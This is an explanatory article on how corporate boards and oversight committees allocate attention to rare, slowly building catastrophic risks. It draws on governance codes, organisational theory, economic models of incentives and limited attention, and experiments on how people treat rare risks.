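# How oversight bodies allocate attention to slow-building, low-probability technological risks

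## Boards, committees and the problem of rare risks that build slowly

An oversight body is a board, board committee, trust or standing panel that supervises an organisation's managers without running the operation itself. Such bodies typically meet a handful of times a year to approve accounts, follow results, appoint and pay senior executives, check that the company obeys the law, and watch over the risks it takes. A few of those risks are unlikely in any one year but could ruin the company or kill people far outside it. Organisational theorists, psychologists, finance researchers and accident investigators have studied how much time overseers give to such risks, and why it is sometimes very little.

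Much of the evidence comes from banks and hazardous industries. Frontier AI companies, which develop some of the most capable AI models available, now face the same problem. Their main oversight bodies include OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the board of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

### What boards do and why they use committees

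A company's board of directors stands between its shareholders and its managers. Managers propose a strategy and carry it out. The board reviews the strategy, monitors the results, and chooses the chief executive, whom it can replace if necessary. Under the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the board is accountable to the company and its shareholders for this work. Some countries, such as Germany, separate a supervisory board of outsiders from a management board of executives. Others, such as Britain, have a single board of executives and non-executive directors, who have no management job at the company.

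The OECD principles expect a board to specify the types and degree of risk that the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. Banks write this down in a risk appetite statement, which the board approves. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, says the statement should combine numerical measures, such as losses relative to capital, with written boundaries for risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation.

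The chief risk officer runs the function that measures and reports risk across the company. At a bank, this officer drafts the risk appetite with the chief executive and the finance chief, and must promptly alert the board when a breach of a limit threatens to take the bank beyond what the board approved. The job can involve reporting bad news about colleagues' most profitable business, so the BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary of international banking standards, calls for a chief risk officer who is independent and has access to the board. It also calls for the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's appointment and dismissal.

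A board committee is a smaller group of directors that examines one area in more depth and reports back to the full board. British listed companies normally have at least three, for nominations, audit and pay, according to the *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) from the FRC, the UK's governance and audit regulator. A risk committee oversees how the company measures and limits its risks, and a safety committee oversees risks of physical or technological harm. Risk committees are often legally required in finance and mostly optional elsewhere.

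One reason to create a separate risk committee is shortage of time. The OECD recommends considering one partly to avoid overloading the audit committee, and the FRC gives similar advice. But the whole board remains responsible for the work it delegates. A slow-building risk may therefore have to be put on two agendas, first the committee's and then the board's, where an hour of committee discussion can shrink to a few minutes of oral report.

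### Agendas, board packs and minutes

The chair sets the board's agenda with help from the company secretary, who looks after board procedure. British guidance makes the chair responsible for leaving enough time for every item and for seeing that debate is not cut short. The Financial Reporting Council's list of risk factors for poor decisions includes lack of time for debate, poor papers, and managers' tendency to bring matters to the board for sign-off rather than discussion. The list reflects the regulator's experience and does not measure how often each failing occurs.

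Managers write most of the board pack, the set of papers that directors receive before a meeting and base their discussion on. The FRC asks for papers that are accurate, clear and up to date, contain a summary, and state what the board expects of directors on each issue. Even a good pack is a selection, so a danger that managers have overlooked or decided to leave out will usually be missing from the papers. Non-executive directors typically have less access to information than key managers do, though they can partly compensate by visiting sites, commissioning outside advice, or talking directly to the internal auditor and the chief risk officer.

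The FRC suggests that minutes of significant decisions document the discussion, including the issues directors raised and the reasons for the outcome. Many minutes contain much less detail, which makes it harder to reconstruct what a board knew. When minutes record only that directors "noted" a report, the directors may have debated it thoroughly or not at all.

### What counts as a slow-building rare risk

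A slow-building rare risk is a possible catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year and whose causes accumulate over months or years with few visible losses. *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*, from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a research body in Lausanne, gives a similar definition. It describes risks whose development is "hardly discernible at first or by non-experts" and which may end in an abrupt change of state. The paper focuses on whole societies, economies and ecosystems, but smaller-scale risks can develop in the same way, such as corrosion spreading through a pressure vessel or a bank's growing dependence on lenders who can withdraw overnight.

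Rare risks that build slowly should be distinguished from three similar cases. One is the sudden accident, in which cause and harm are close together: a worker slips from a ladder, or lightning strikes a tank. The psychologist James Reason made a related distinction between individual accidents, where the hazard is near and the defences are few, and organisational accidents, which happen to complex systems with many layers of protection. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Mistakes by front-line staff open holes that soon close, while weaknesses left by designers, builders and managers, which he called latent conditions, can lie dormant for years. A disaster happens only when the holes line up, so it may occur in seconds even though much of its cause is old.

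Frequent small losses, such as card fraud or minor injuries, produce statistics, so a director can follow the trend from one quarterly report to the next. The IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) observe that threats with known, recurring patterns can be predicted precisely. Directors have no comparable series of data for a rare risk that builds slowly.

The remaining case is an event that nobody could have foreseen, where changing the agenda would not have helped. With a slow-building rare risk, someone inside or outside the company could have described in advance how the catastrophe might happen, even without knowing its date or probability. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because almost any disaster looks more foreseeable once it has happened.

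### Why a clean record carries little information

James Reason borrowed the idea of safety as a "dynamic non-event" from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. Keeping a hazardous plant safe takes constant work, and when that work succeeds, nothing happens. Because people see nothing that draws their attention, they readily conclude that nothing will go wrong as long as they carry on as before.

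An invented example shows how misleading a run of years without a catastrophe can be. At one plant, the chance of a catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year. At a second plant, it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, reaching 6.4% in the seventh. The first plant has a 99.3% chance of getting through the seven years without a catastrophe, and the second has an 88% chance. Both boards will most likely see seven clean years, although the annual risk at the second plant is by then 64 times as high as in the first year.

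Surgeons and drug testers also face harms that have not yet occurred, and medical statisticians have a rule for estimating how likely such harms could be. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The Canadian statistician Hanley proposed this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon. Thirty years without an event at a company therefore rule out only an annual chance above about 10%. It would take some 3,000 such years to show that the chance was below one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant. If the danger has been growing, the safer early years can make the current risk look too low.

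More data of the same kind would not fully solve the problem. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the total probability of outcomes not yet seen in a sample to within a given percentage error for every possible distribution. Overseers therefore need some assumption about how rare events arise that comes from outside the sample, such as from engineering analysis or a tested account of how a failure would unfold. When someone reports no harmful events, overseers can also ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many cases they watched and for how long, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who pool medical studies.

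In Norway, for example, the government was reorganising air navigation along commercial lines in the early 2000s, and the transport ministry received warnings that safety margins had shrunk. The country's accident investigators reviewed the matter in 2005. According to *The art of measuring nothing* (Lofquist, 2010), they judged the level of safety to be high, but said there were too few accidents to prove statistically that flying had become safer or more dangerous. They also warned that the harmful effects of such changes seldom show up as accidents for several years. Pilots and air traffic controllers, meanwhile, believed that safety had noticeably declined over the previous five years. Their belief did not prove a decline, but it was information that could not be found in the accident record. The leaders who had to weigh it were also answering for financial results that anyone could check.

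### A fixed budget of hours

A board has a fixed number of hours in a year and must share them among many items, some of which have deadlines. The FRC advises audit committees to meet at least three times a year, on dates that match the financial reporting cycle. It also advises companies to send out the papers for the annual shareholders' meeting at least 20 working days ahead. Accounts, compliance reports, approvals and performance updates make up the routine business that returns at every meeting. A review of a slow-building risk usually has no deadline. It is crowded out when other items use up the available time and it slips to the next meeting, where it faces the same competition.

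Each postponement can look harmless. Suppose a $10 billion catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a serious review would lead to measures that halve that chance. Delaying the review by one quarter then has an expected cost of about $12.5 million. But there is a 99.75% chance that no catastrophe occurs that quarter, and the directors will probably never see a sign that the delay cost anything. They can postpone the review every quarter for ten years and still see no harm.

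The same arithmetic can also justify a short discussion. If the review would remove only a hundredth of the danger, delaying it by a quarter costs about $250,000, and another item may deserve the hour more. A short discussion therefore does not by itself show that the board neglected the risk. That also depends on what the directors could have changed and whether someone else was already doing the work.

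### Inattention or deliberate acceptance

An oversight body may neglect a risk for two broad reasons, inattention and deliberate acceptance. Inattention means that the directors did not notice the risk, did not understand what it meant, or never got round to it. This follows the management scholar William Ocasio, who defined attention broadly to include noticing and interpreting an issue as well as spending time on it. Deliberate acceptance means that the directors understood the risk reasonably well and had reasons to live with it. They may have thought the expected profit worth the danger or the remedy too expensive. They may also have known that most of the harm would fall on people other than shareholders, in which case a choice that suits the company can be bad for everyone else.

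Protected meeting time, better board papers and escalation triggers (measurable events that oblige managers to bring an issue to the board) can help directors who have not noticed a risk. They will help much less when directors have noticed the risk and already decided how to handle it. Outsiders would then have to change the directors' incentives, through legal liability, regulation or pay, or give the decision to someone with different interests.

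Real cases are hard to sort this way. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later conceded that balancing the books should have come first, "but there was always something else more pressing". That sounds like crowding out, but Reason took it to mean that the managers were not alarmed enough to act. That reading is closer to acceptance, although the managers had badly underestimated the danger.

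Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish inattention from acceptance. Inattention is more likely if the board pack never mentioned the danger or buried it in an appendix. Acceptance should leave traces of reasoning, such as a comparison of options, a stated limit, or a condition under which the board would change its mind. The Financial Stability Board found that boards that approve a risk appetite statement tend to understand it better than boards that only receive or note it, and it tells bank supervisors to check minutes and papers for signs of rubber-stamping. The strongest evidence is how directors respond when someone explains the danger to them plainly. If they act at once, they probably had not taken it in before. If they understand the warning but carry on as before, the problem was not a lack of agenda time.

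Rational calculation and limited attention can often explain the same behaviour. *Attention and organizations*, a research survey by Jonaityte and Warglien, discusses workers who concentrate their effort just before an evaluation and slacken afterwards, a pattern that either would explain equally well. Incentives make the two explanations harder to separate, because rewarding people for one task draws their attention away from others. A director may fail to notice a danger partly because nobody has given them a reason to look.

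Different sources of evidence on oversight bodies show different parts of this problem. Theory can specify how attention might fail, and experiments can vary one cause at a time, though usually with volunteers and small stakes. Minutes give the most direct view of board discussions. The economists Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained unusually complete minutes from nine Israeli companies, but the state controlled all nine, and the NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012) cautions that this may limit how widely the findings apply. Comparisons across many banks can test whether those with risk committees or powerful risk officers lose less in a crisis, but they don't show what anyone discussed. Official inquiries can establish who knew what and when, but they almost always begin after a disaster, when events are easier to explain, as a researcher quoted by Lofquist points out.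 They also leave out boards that gave a danger just as little time but avoided disaster by luck.

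## Theories of how organisations distribute attention

Most theories of attention in organisations go back to the political scientist Herbert Simon. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he argued that people cannot consider every option or trace every consequence, so their decisions rest on the few things they attend to. Organisations narrow those things further by giving each person tasks, goals and reports that direct their attention to some aspects of a situation and away from others. Simon saw this as useful as well as limiting, because nobody could do a job without ignoring most of what goes on in the organisation.

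More information does not remove the limit on attention. *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes a 1971 essay in which Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". If a warning appears in a 400-page board pack, the length of the pack may make it less likely that any director reads the warning.

Simon and his colleagues also looked at how managers use figures. In 1954 they studied the controller's department, which handles budgets and accounts, in seven organisations. According to Jonaityte and Warglien, the study found that managers used the numbers partly as a scorecard and partly to decide which problems to look into, and that senior people stepped in when a figure was out of line. This works well for overspending, but a slow-building, rare risk may not push any figure out of line until very late, so directors who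 rely on exceptions have no prompt to ask about it.

### Routine work and conflicting goals

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon proposed that daily routine drives out planning. They called this a "Gresham's law" of planning, after the economic rule that bad money drives out good. People who have both repetitive, well-defined tasks and open-ended ones tend to do the repetitive ones first, even when they are not especially short of time. Routine tasks usually have clear goals and deadlines, which a review of a rare risk typically lacks. If March and Simon were right, an oversight board that set aside time for such a review might still fill it with routine business.

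Richard Cyert and March added conflict to this account in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Different groups in a company want different things and rarely agree on a consistent ranking of goals, so managers attend to the goals one at a time. If production staff want steady output and sales staff want to satisfy customers, managers first smooth production and then deal with the customers. Cyert and March called this the "quasi-resolution of conflict", because nobody has settled how much of one goal to give up for the other. A board might likewise approve a faster product launch in April and a stricter safety policy in June without ever weighing speed against safety.

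Some evidence suggests that attention does move between goals in this way. Jonaityte and Warglien cite Henrich Greve's 2008 study of insurance companies, which found that firms turned their attention to growing larger once they had met their profit goals. If directors treat safety similarly, they may turn to it only after meeting their profit goals, and a company that keeps missing them might never attend to it.

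In 1972 Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen went further with their garbage can model. Problems, decision-makers and occasions for making a decision arrive in separate streams, and timing largely determines which of them meet. Most decisions in the model solve no problem, because people make them before the relevant problem arrives or after it has moved to another meeting. On this view, a warning might fail simply because it arrived a week after the annual risk review.

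### Ocasio's attention-based view

By the 1990s, some researchers were studying the mental limits and routines of decision-makers, while others treated organisations as loosely connected streams of events. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) tried to return to Simon's approach, which combined individual thinking with organisational structure. He divided what people attend to into issues, meaning the problems, opportunities and threats they recognise, and answers, meaning the actions they can think of taking.

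**Focus of attention.** Decision-makers can attend to only a few issues and answers at a time, and their actions depend on which ones they attend to. People act faster and more accurately on whatever they concentrate on. Practice reduces the effort a task requires, so an experienced driver can change gear without thinking. Directors can review familiar accounts partly out of habit, but an unfamiliar danger requires deliberate thought, which is more limited.

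**Situated attention.** What people focus on depends on the setting they are in. Ocasio's evidence came from field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People dropped less litter in clean places than in dirty ones. They dropped even less where a single piece of litter lay on otherwise clean ground, or where they had just seen someone else drop litter in a clean place. Imitation cannot explain that result, and the researchers concluded that the lone piece of litter had reminded people of the norm against littering. In a committee meeting, the setting includes the place, the seating, the papers, the length of the meeting and the order of the agenda. Ocasio expected production problems to be more prominent in a meeting at a factory than in one at headquarters.

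**Structural distribution of attention.** A company's rules, resources, job roles and influential people determine which issues go to which meetings and who is there to discuss them. People can also influence meetings they don't attend. Ocasio gives the example of a chief executive who has no seat on the board's pay committee but still shapes what its members consider. He also cites Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions at a large American company, in which managers at each level defined the situation differently and attended to different issues. Simon had made a similar point about boards, whose major decisions evolve out of many smaller ones made by individuals and committees. By the time directors see a proposal, other people have usually settled what it is about.

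### How an engineer's warning can fail to reach the board

An invented case shows how each principle can stop a warning. An inspection engineer at a chemical company finds that the wall of a pressure vessel is corroding faster than its designers assumed. The wall is still thicker than the legal minimum, but if the vessel burst, toxic gas could spread over a nearby town. The engineer writes a two-page memo about the corrosion.

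The structural distribution of attention may keep the memo from going beyond its first recipient. Inspection results go to the maintenance manager, who is responsible for repair costs and lost production. The manager schedules a repair for the next planned shutdown, 18 months away, which is a sensible response to a maintenance problem. Company rules require a report to headquarters only after an injury or a gas release, and neither has happened. The memo therefore never reaches anyone responsible for catastrophic risk, even though no one has tried to hide it.

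Suppose the plant manager sends it on anyway and it reaches the safety committee, where the setting affects how members see it. The committee meets at headquarters, 800 kilometres from the vessel. The item is ninth of eleven, after a long discussion of a recent fine, and the chair has allowed ten minutes for it. The cover sheet describes a request to bring forward $3 million of maintenance spending, so the members compare it with other maintenance requests. The engineer is not there. If the same people had met at the plant, within sight of the houses, they might have asked what would happen to the town.

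The last obstacle is the directors' own focus, because most of them are thinking about a takeover offer when the committee's chair mentions the vessel in a two-minute report to the full board. Some assume it is a technical matter that engineers will handle. Others see the danger but cannot think of anything to do about it, because nobody has worked out the cost of an early shutdown or a replacement vessel. Ocasio counted possible actions as part of what people attend to, and a warning without costed options leaves directors much more to work out in those two minutes.

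These failures need different remedies. An escalation trigger based on the rate of corrosion would send the memo beyond the maintenance department, a site visit would change how the committee sees the vessel, and options with cost estimates would help the board act.

### From the amount of attention to its quality

A company may miss a danger because people at different levels are paying attention to different things. In *Attentional Triangulation*, Rerup (2009) used qualitative records covering a long period to trace an unexpected crisis at Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that makes diabetes drugs. He found that attention to the issues had varied along the chain of command and that people had failed to put weak signs of danger together.

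Rerup distinguished three qualities of attention, which together make up attentional triangulation. Stability means keeping an issue in focus over time, vividness means understanding it in detail, and coherence means that people in different parts of the organisation attend to it in an aligned way. The engineer in the invented case has a stable and vivid view of the corroding vessel, but it does not cohere with the board's view. A board that looks every quarter at a line reading "major accident: low likelihood" has stability without much vividness. Rerup developed the concept from one company's crisis, so that crisis cannot also be used to test it.

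Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, reviewed eight new articles and noted a similar shift of interest from the quantity of attention to its quality. They stress that an organisation's attention is not fixed in quantity. One person can think about only so much at a time, but a company can spread issues across people and meetings. So although the full board's hours are limited, a committee or specialist staff can increase the number of dangers the company watches.

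In one of the articles, Mack, Cho and Yi followed American banks from 2002 to 2010. When the mortgage crisis emerged, banks whose top managers had shown focused and consistent attention were more likely to change course by reducing their exposure to property loans. This is useful evidence that the quality of attention is associated with a better response. But the crisis was already visible by then, and good management might explain both the closer attention and the faster reaction.

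The other articles rely more on case studies and theory. Kudesia and Lang combined 80 case studies of 42 crises to work out how parts of an organisation's structure affect Rerup's three qualities. Bartel and Rockmann argue that attention is hard to sustain and align when colleagues do not trust one another enough to share information. Vuori argues that physical objects can provoke stronger emotions than written reports and so hold attention longer, which may be another reason to take directors to see the vessel. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs better measures of attention and better evidence that it causes the outcomes researchers attribute to it.

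### Why measured work displaces unmeasured work

Economists have studied how pay affects the distribution of attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to divide effort among several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. Effort spent on one task makes effort on the others harder for the worker, so a bonus for one task increases effort on that task and draws effort away from the rest.

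One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. Suppose that a job done with no care is worthless to the owner. If the owner offers a bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all the effort into speed, because extra care brings no extra pay. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to prefer one kind of work to the other and is willing to follow the owner's wishes. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and the owner could easily reward it. The result holds only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

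In less extreme cases a small bonus may be best. Let *B*₁ be the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *d* the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus per unit is

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

Suppose an extra hour spent on quarterly sales is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of safety work worth $150 an hour. The best bonus is $25 per hour of sales work, a quarter of what that work is worth. If the safety work is worth $250 an hour, the same calculation gives minus $25. A negative bonus is impractical because workers can usually make their measured results look worse without any loss to themselves, so the employer's best choice is to pay no bonus.

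A chief executive whose bonus depends on revenue and launch dates has a reason to spend less time on a danger that affects neither, and perhaps to give it less space in the board pack. This applies less directly to non-executive directors, many of whom receive fixed fees, although those who own shares may still gain from good short-term results.

Researchers have found evidence of this kind of displacement in ordinary work. Jonaityte and Warglien cite research showing that employees on piece rates are less likely to help their colleagues. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American electronics companies, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. That fits their prediction that hard-to-measure work favours employment with weak bonuses. Both findings concern everyday tasks,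 so they do not show how executives treat a catastrophe that may never happen.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another. A risk officer whose pay does not depend on sales fits this logic, as does a separate safety committee. Separation protects the specialists' time, but the full board must still weigh their reports against revenue and launch dates.

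### Choosing not to prepare for a rare event

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), in *Lack of preparation for rare events*, showed how sensible people might be badly prepared for a catastrophe even if no bonus distracts them. People in their model must decide in advance what they would do in normal times and in a rare event. Thinking makes them less uncertain about the best action, but they can process only a limited amount of information. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt call them "consciously unprepared" because they know that part of their plan is poor or missing.

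The working-paper version, *Inattention to Rare Events* (2014), sets out the mathematics in detail. Let *p* be the probability of a situation, *δ* the cost of a mistake of a given size, and *Ω* the uncertainty about the best action that remains after thinking. The expected loss from acting badly in that situation is *δΩ*. People who give some thought to both situations do best by dividing their attention so that

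*p*ᵣ*δ*ᵣ*Ω*ᵣ = *p*ₙ*δ*ₙ*Ω*ₙ,

where *r* stands for the rare event and *n* for normal times. If the rare event is a thousand times less likely, the expected loss from acting badly once it happens is a thousand times larger. A company can therefore be well run from day to day and still handle an emergency very badly.

How much attention an event deserves depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely the event is. Suppose one event is a thousand times rarer than another, and people start equally unsure about what to do in each. They should divide their attention equally if a mistake in the rare event does a thousand times as much harm, but give the rare event much less if mistakes are equally harmful in both. The model measures attention in bits, and each bit given to an event halves the typical error in judging what to do. When mistakes are equally harmful, someone with ten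 bits would give about two and a half to the rare event, and someone with fewer than five would do best to ignore it.

Limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, makes preparation worse. In the model, it caps people's losses. People are already likely to make bigger mistakes in the rare event, so they reach the cap more often in that event, and the incentive to prepare falls most for the event they understand least. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt compared people's choices with those of a planner who also counts the losses beyond the cap. Under reasonable conditions, the planner wants people to think more about the rare event, even if they perform somewhat worse in normal times.

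If there is no limited liability, and one person's results do not depend on what others do, people in the model divide their attention just as the planner would. Limited attention alone therefore does not show that a board is spending its time badly. The directors' interests must also differ from everyone else's, or their beliefs must be mistaken. This conclusion assumes that the planner cares only about the people in the model. If a catastrophe would also hurt outsiders, and the planner counts that harm, the directors' division of attention again differs from the planner's.

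When people benefit from acting as others do, they also have less reason to prepare for an emergency if others fail to prepare. Experience of normal times does not help much in an emergency unless the right actions in the two situations are closely related. If the correlation between them is 0.5, even perfect knowledge of what to do in normal times removes only a quarter of the uncertainty (measured by variance) about what to do in an emergency.

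Long periods without an event also affect attention. In one example, people start with a correct estimate that the event has a 1% chance of occurring in each period. After 100 periods without it, they rationally lower the estimate to 0.5%. When the event occurs in the next period, their estimate returns to about 1%, and their attention rises with it. The true chance has not changed, and a run of 100 periods without the event is not unusual, with about a 37% chance of happening. Laboratory experiments can test whether people revise their beliefs about rare events this way.

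Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power, workers opened the emergency manual and found no instructions for venting a reactor without electricity. Yet officials from the plant's operator had attended a meeting in 2009 at which someone raised a similar earthquake and tsunami from the year 869. The economists make a comparable point about the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008. In the 13 months before the failure, market prices implied an average default probability of about 3%. Officials nevertheless spent most of the final weekend planning a sale and very little on what to do if no sale was possible.

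In both cases the event was improbable but conceivable. That is consistent with the model, but the economists chose the cases after the disasters, and neither case shows that anyone consciously decided to leave a plan blank. The Fukushima manual may have left out a total loss of power because nobody writing it thought of the possibility. The British sociologist Barry Turner's account of disasters that incubate unnoticed would fit that explanation equally well.

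Conscious lack of preparation falls between inattention and deliberate acceptance. Directors who decide not to study a risk do not know what a study would have shown, but they have accepted not knowing. A rule that reserves an hour for the risk could help if they used the hour to think hard about it, but if their interests stayed the same, they would have little reason to do more than discuss it superficially.

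### What an hour of attention is worth

A simple calculation shows why a fully attentive board might still skip a catastrophic risk. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in a year, and that an hour of board attention would cut that chance by one fiftieth, from 1% to 0.98%. If the company would bear $50 billion of the loss, the hour is worth

0.01 × 1/50 × $50 billion = $10 million

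to the company. If society as a whole would lose $500 billion, including the company's share, the same hour is worth $100 million to society.

Suppose an hour of routine business is worth $20 million to shareholders. A board that serves only its shareholders will choose the routine business, even if every director knows all these figures, because shareholders gain $10 million from that choice. If the routine hour is also worth $20 million to society, society loses $80 million.

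All five inputs (the 1%, the one fiftieth, the $50 billion, the $500 billion and the $20 million) are invented, and changing any one of them can change the answer. Each row below changes only one input.

| Assumption | Value of the hour to the company | Value of the hour to society | Better choice for shareholders | Better choice for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 million | $100 million | Routine business | The risk |
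| Yearly chance is 3% | $30 million | $300 million | The risk | The risk |
| The benefit of the hour lasts three years | About $30 million | About $300 million | The risk | The risk |
| Company bears $150 billion of the loss | $30 million | $100 million | The risk | The risk |
| Next routine hour is worth only $5 million | $10 million | $100 million | The risk | The risk |
| The hour cuts the chance by only 1/500 | $1 million | $10 million | Routine business | Routine business |

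It is probably hardest to estimate what share of the risk an hour of the board's attention removes. An hour that leads the board to replace a dangerous vessel could remove most of the risk for many years, while an hour listening to a general presentation might remove none. The value of routine business also falls as the board does more of it. The first hour on the accounts may prevent a serious error, but the tenth may add little, so it is more useful to compare an hour on the risk with the next hour of routine business than with the average one.

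Making the company legally responsible for more of the harm would help only up to a point. The hour has to be worth at least $20 million to compete with routine business, so the company must bear at least $100 billion of the loss. If all its shares are worth $50 billion, shareholders cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders. Compulsory insurance priced according to the risk, or a regulator with the power to require safety measures, could close some of the gap.

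In this example, better board papers would change the decision only if the company's interests were already close enough to society's. Suppose the directors wrongly believe that the yearly chance is 0.5%. They then value the hour at $5 million to the company, and correcting the mistake raises this to $10 million, which is still too little to justify spending the hour on the risk. But if the company would bear $150 billion of the loss, the correction raises the value from $15 million to $30 million, and the board should now take up the risk.

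### Telling the theories apart

All these theories can explain why a board neglects a rare risk, and most can explain why it pays attention after a disaster, so neither observation helps much in choosing between them. The theories differ more clearly on what would bring the board's attention back to the risk before a disaster.

If March and Simon are right, a deadline and a well-defined task should be enough to get a risk review done, even if directors learn nothing new about the danger and their pay stays the same. Cyert and March's account implies that attention to safety rises and falls with progress towards other goals, such as this year's profit. Ocasio's account implies that the same directors with the same information would discuss a risk differently if it came first on the agenda or if they met at the plant. Rerup's work suggests checking whether people lower in the organisation already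 understood a danger that the board knew about only in general terms.

The economic models explain attention by what people stand to gain or lose financially. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result implies that smaller bonuses for measured results would lead managers to spend more time on unmeasured safety work, even if the agenda stayed the same. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, people prepare more when they bear more of the loss, and reordering the agenda would make no difference. Board minutes can show what share of an agenda compliance takes up, but a large share does not prove that routine business has displaced more valuable work. As in the worked example, the directors may have decided that routine business was the best use of the hour for shareholders.

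Critics can fairly object that the concept of attention is broad enough to explain any outcome. Ocasio's definition includes both noticing and interpreting, so it can explain a board's inaction as a failure to notice a danger if the board never discussed it, or as a misinterpretation if the board discussed it at length. Ocasio wrote that his framework could account for both stability and change, and called its complexity "both a virtue and a weakness". He also presented it as an initial set of concepts and mechanisms that still needed to be developed into a full theory.

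Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles that build on Ocasio's work and found that researchers still use the parts of his theory that suit them and ignore the rest. Many studies link the make-up of a top management team to its attention and then to the company's performance, but an earlier change in the company's direction may have caused all three. Brielmaier and Friesl also found that researchers had largely overlooked the settings in which people allocate attention, including board meetings.

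The objection is much weaker if researchers measure attention separately from the outcome and say in advance what they expect. They could predict, for example, that directors will ask more questions about a risk when it moves from ninth to first on the agenda, and then count the questions. If the number does not rise, the prediction has failed. This test is much more informative than inferring from an explosion that the board must have been inattentive.

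The economic models are more precise, but they too can be adjusted to fit the outcome. Nobody can observe how many bits of attention a director has, and the probability and cost of a catastrophe are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Anyone who wants a board's neglect to look sensible can usually choose a low enough probability. To test that explanation, researchers would need to know what the directors believed about the risk, and how much of the loss they expected to bear, before anything went wrong.

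## Experiments on how people and groups treat rare risks

Directors may learn about a rare danger from a description, such as an engineer's estimate that a pressure vessel has a 1% chance of bursting each year, or from experience, such as years of meetings at which nobody reports a burst vessel. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience two "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk". Psychologists have compared the two in the laboratory since the early 2000s, mostly with small gambles, and found that people often treat the same odds differently depending on how they learned them.

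### Learning the odds from experience

In one much-studied choice, people can take $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. The gamble pays slightly more on average, but one time in five it pays nothing. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the odds to participants in a 1979 study, only 20% chose the gamble. In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev offered the same odds without describing them, and let people learn by repeatedly pressing two buttons and seeing what they won. This time 63% chose the gamble, as if the rare bad outcome mattered less to them.

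Barron and Erev's participants had made many choices, while Kahneman and Tversky's had made only one. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* reports a 2004 experiment in which Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether repetition caused the difference, using 100 students in Israel. Half the students read the odds. The others pressed the buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, then made a single choice for real money. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

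The problem most like a safety decision was a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble lost 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss was slightly better, like a repair that costs a little less than the damage it prevents. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned the odds by sampling outcomes.

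Small samples explain much of this gap. The students typically stopped after about 15 draws, and in so few draws a rare outcome usually turns up less often than its probability implies. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome. About 285 will see that outcome exactly twice, as the odds imply, but 392 will see it once or never, and 323 three times or more.

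Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later pooled 80 datasets covering more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, which was much smaller than in the 2004 experiment. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and on one measure it almost disappeared when both options were risky. The finding therefore probably applies better to a board deciding whether to pay a known price for protection than to one choosing between two uncertain projects. A more recent experiment that included four of the 2004 problems found a gap of only five points.

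Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that they do, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events even when sampling error is not the cause. When Wulff and colleagues looked at people whose samples closely matched the true odds, the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. If small samples were the only cause, telling directors the true odds should be enough to correct the bias.

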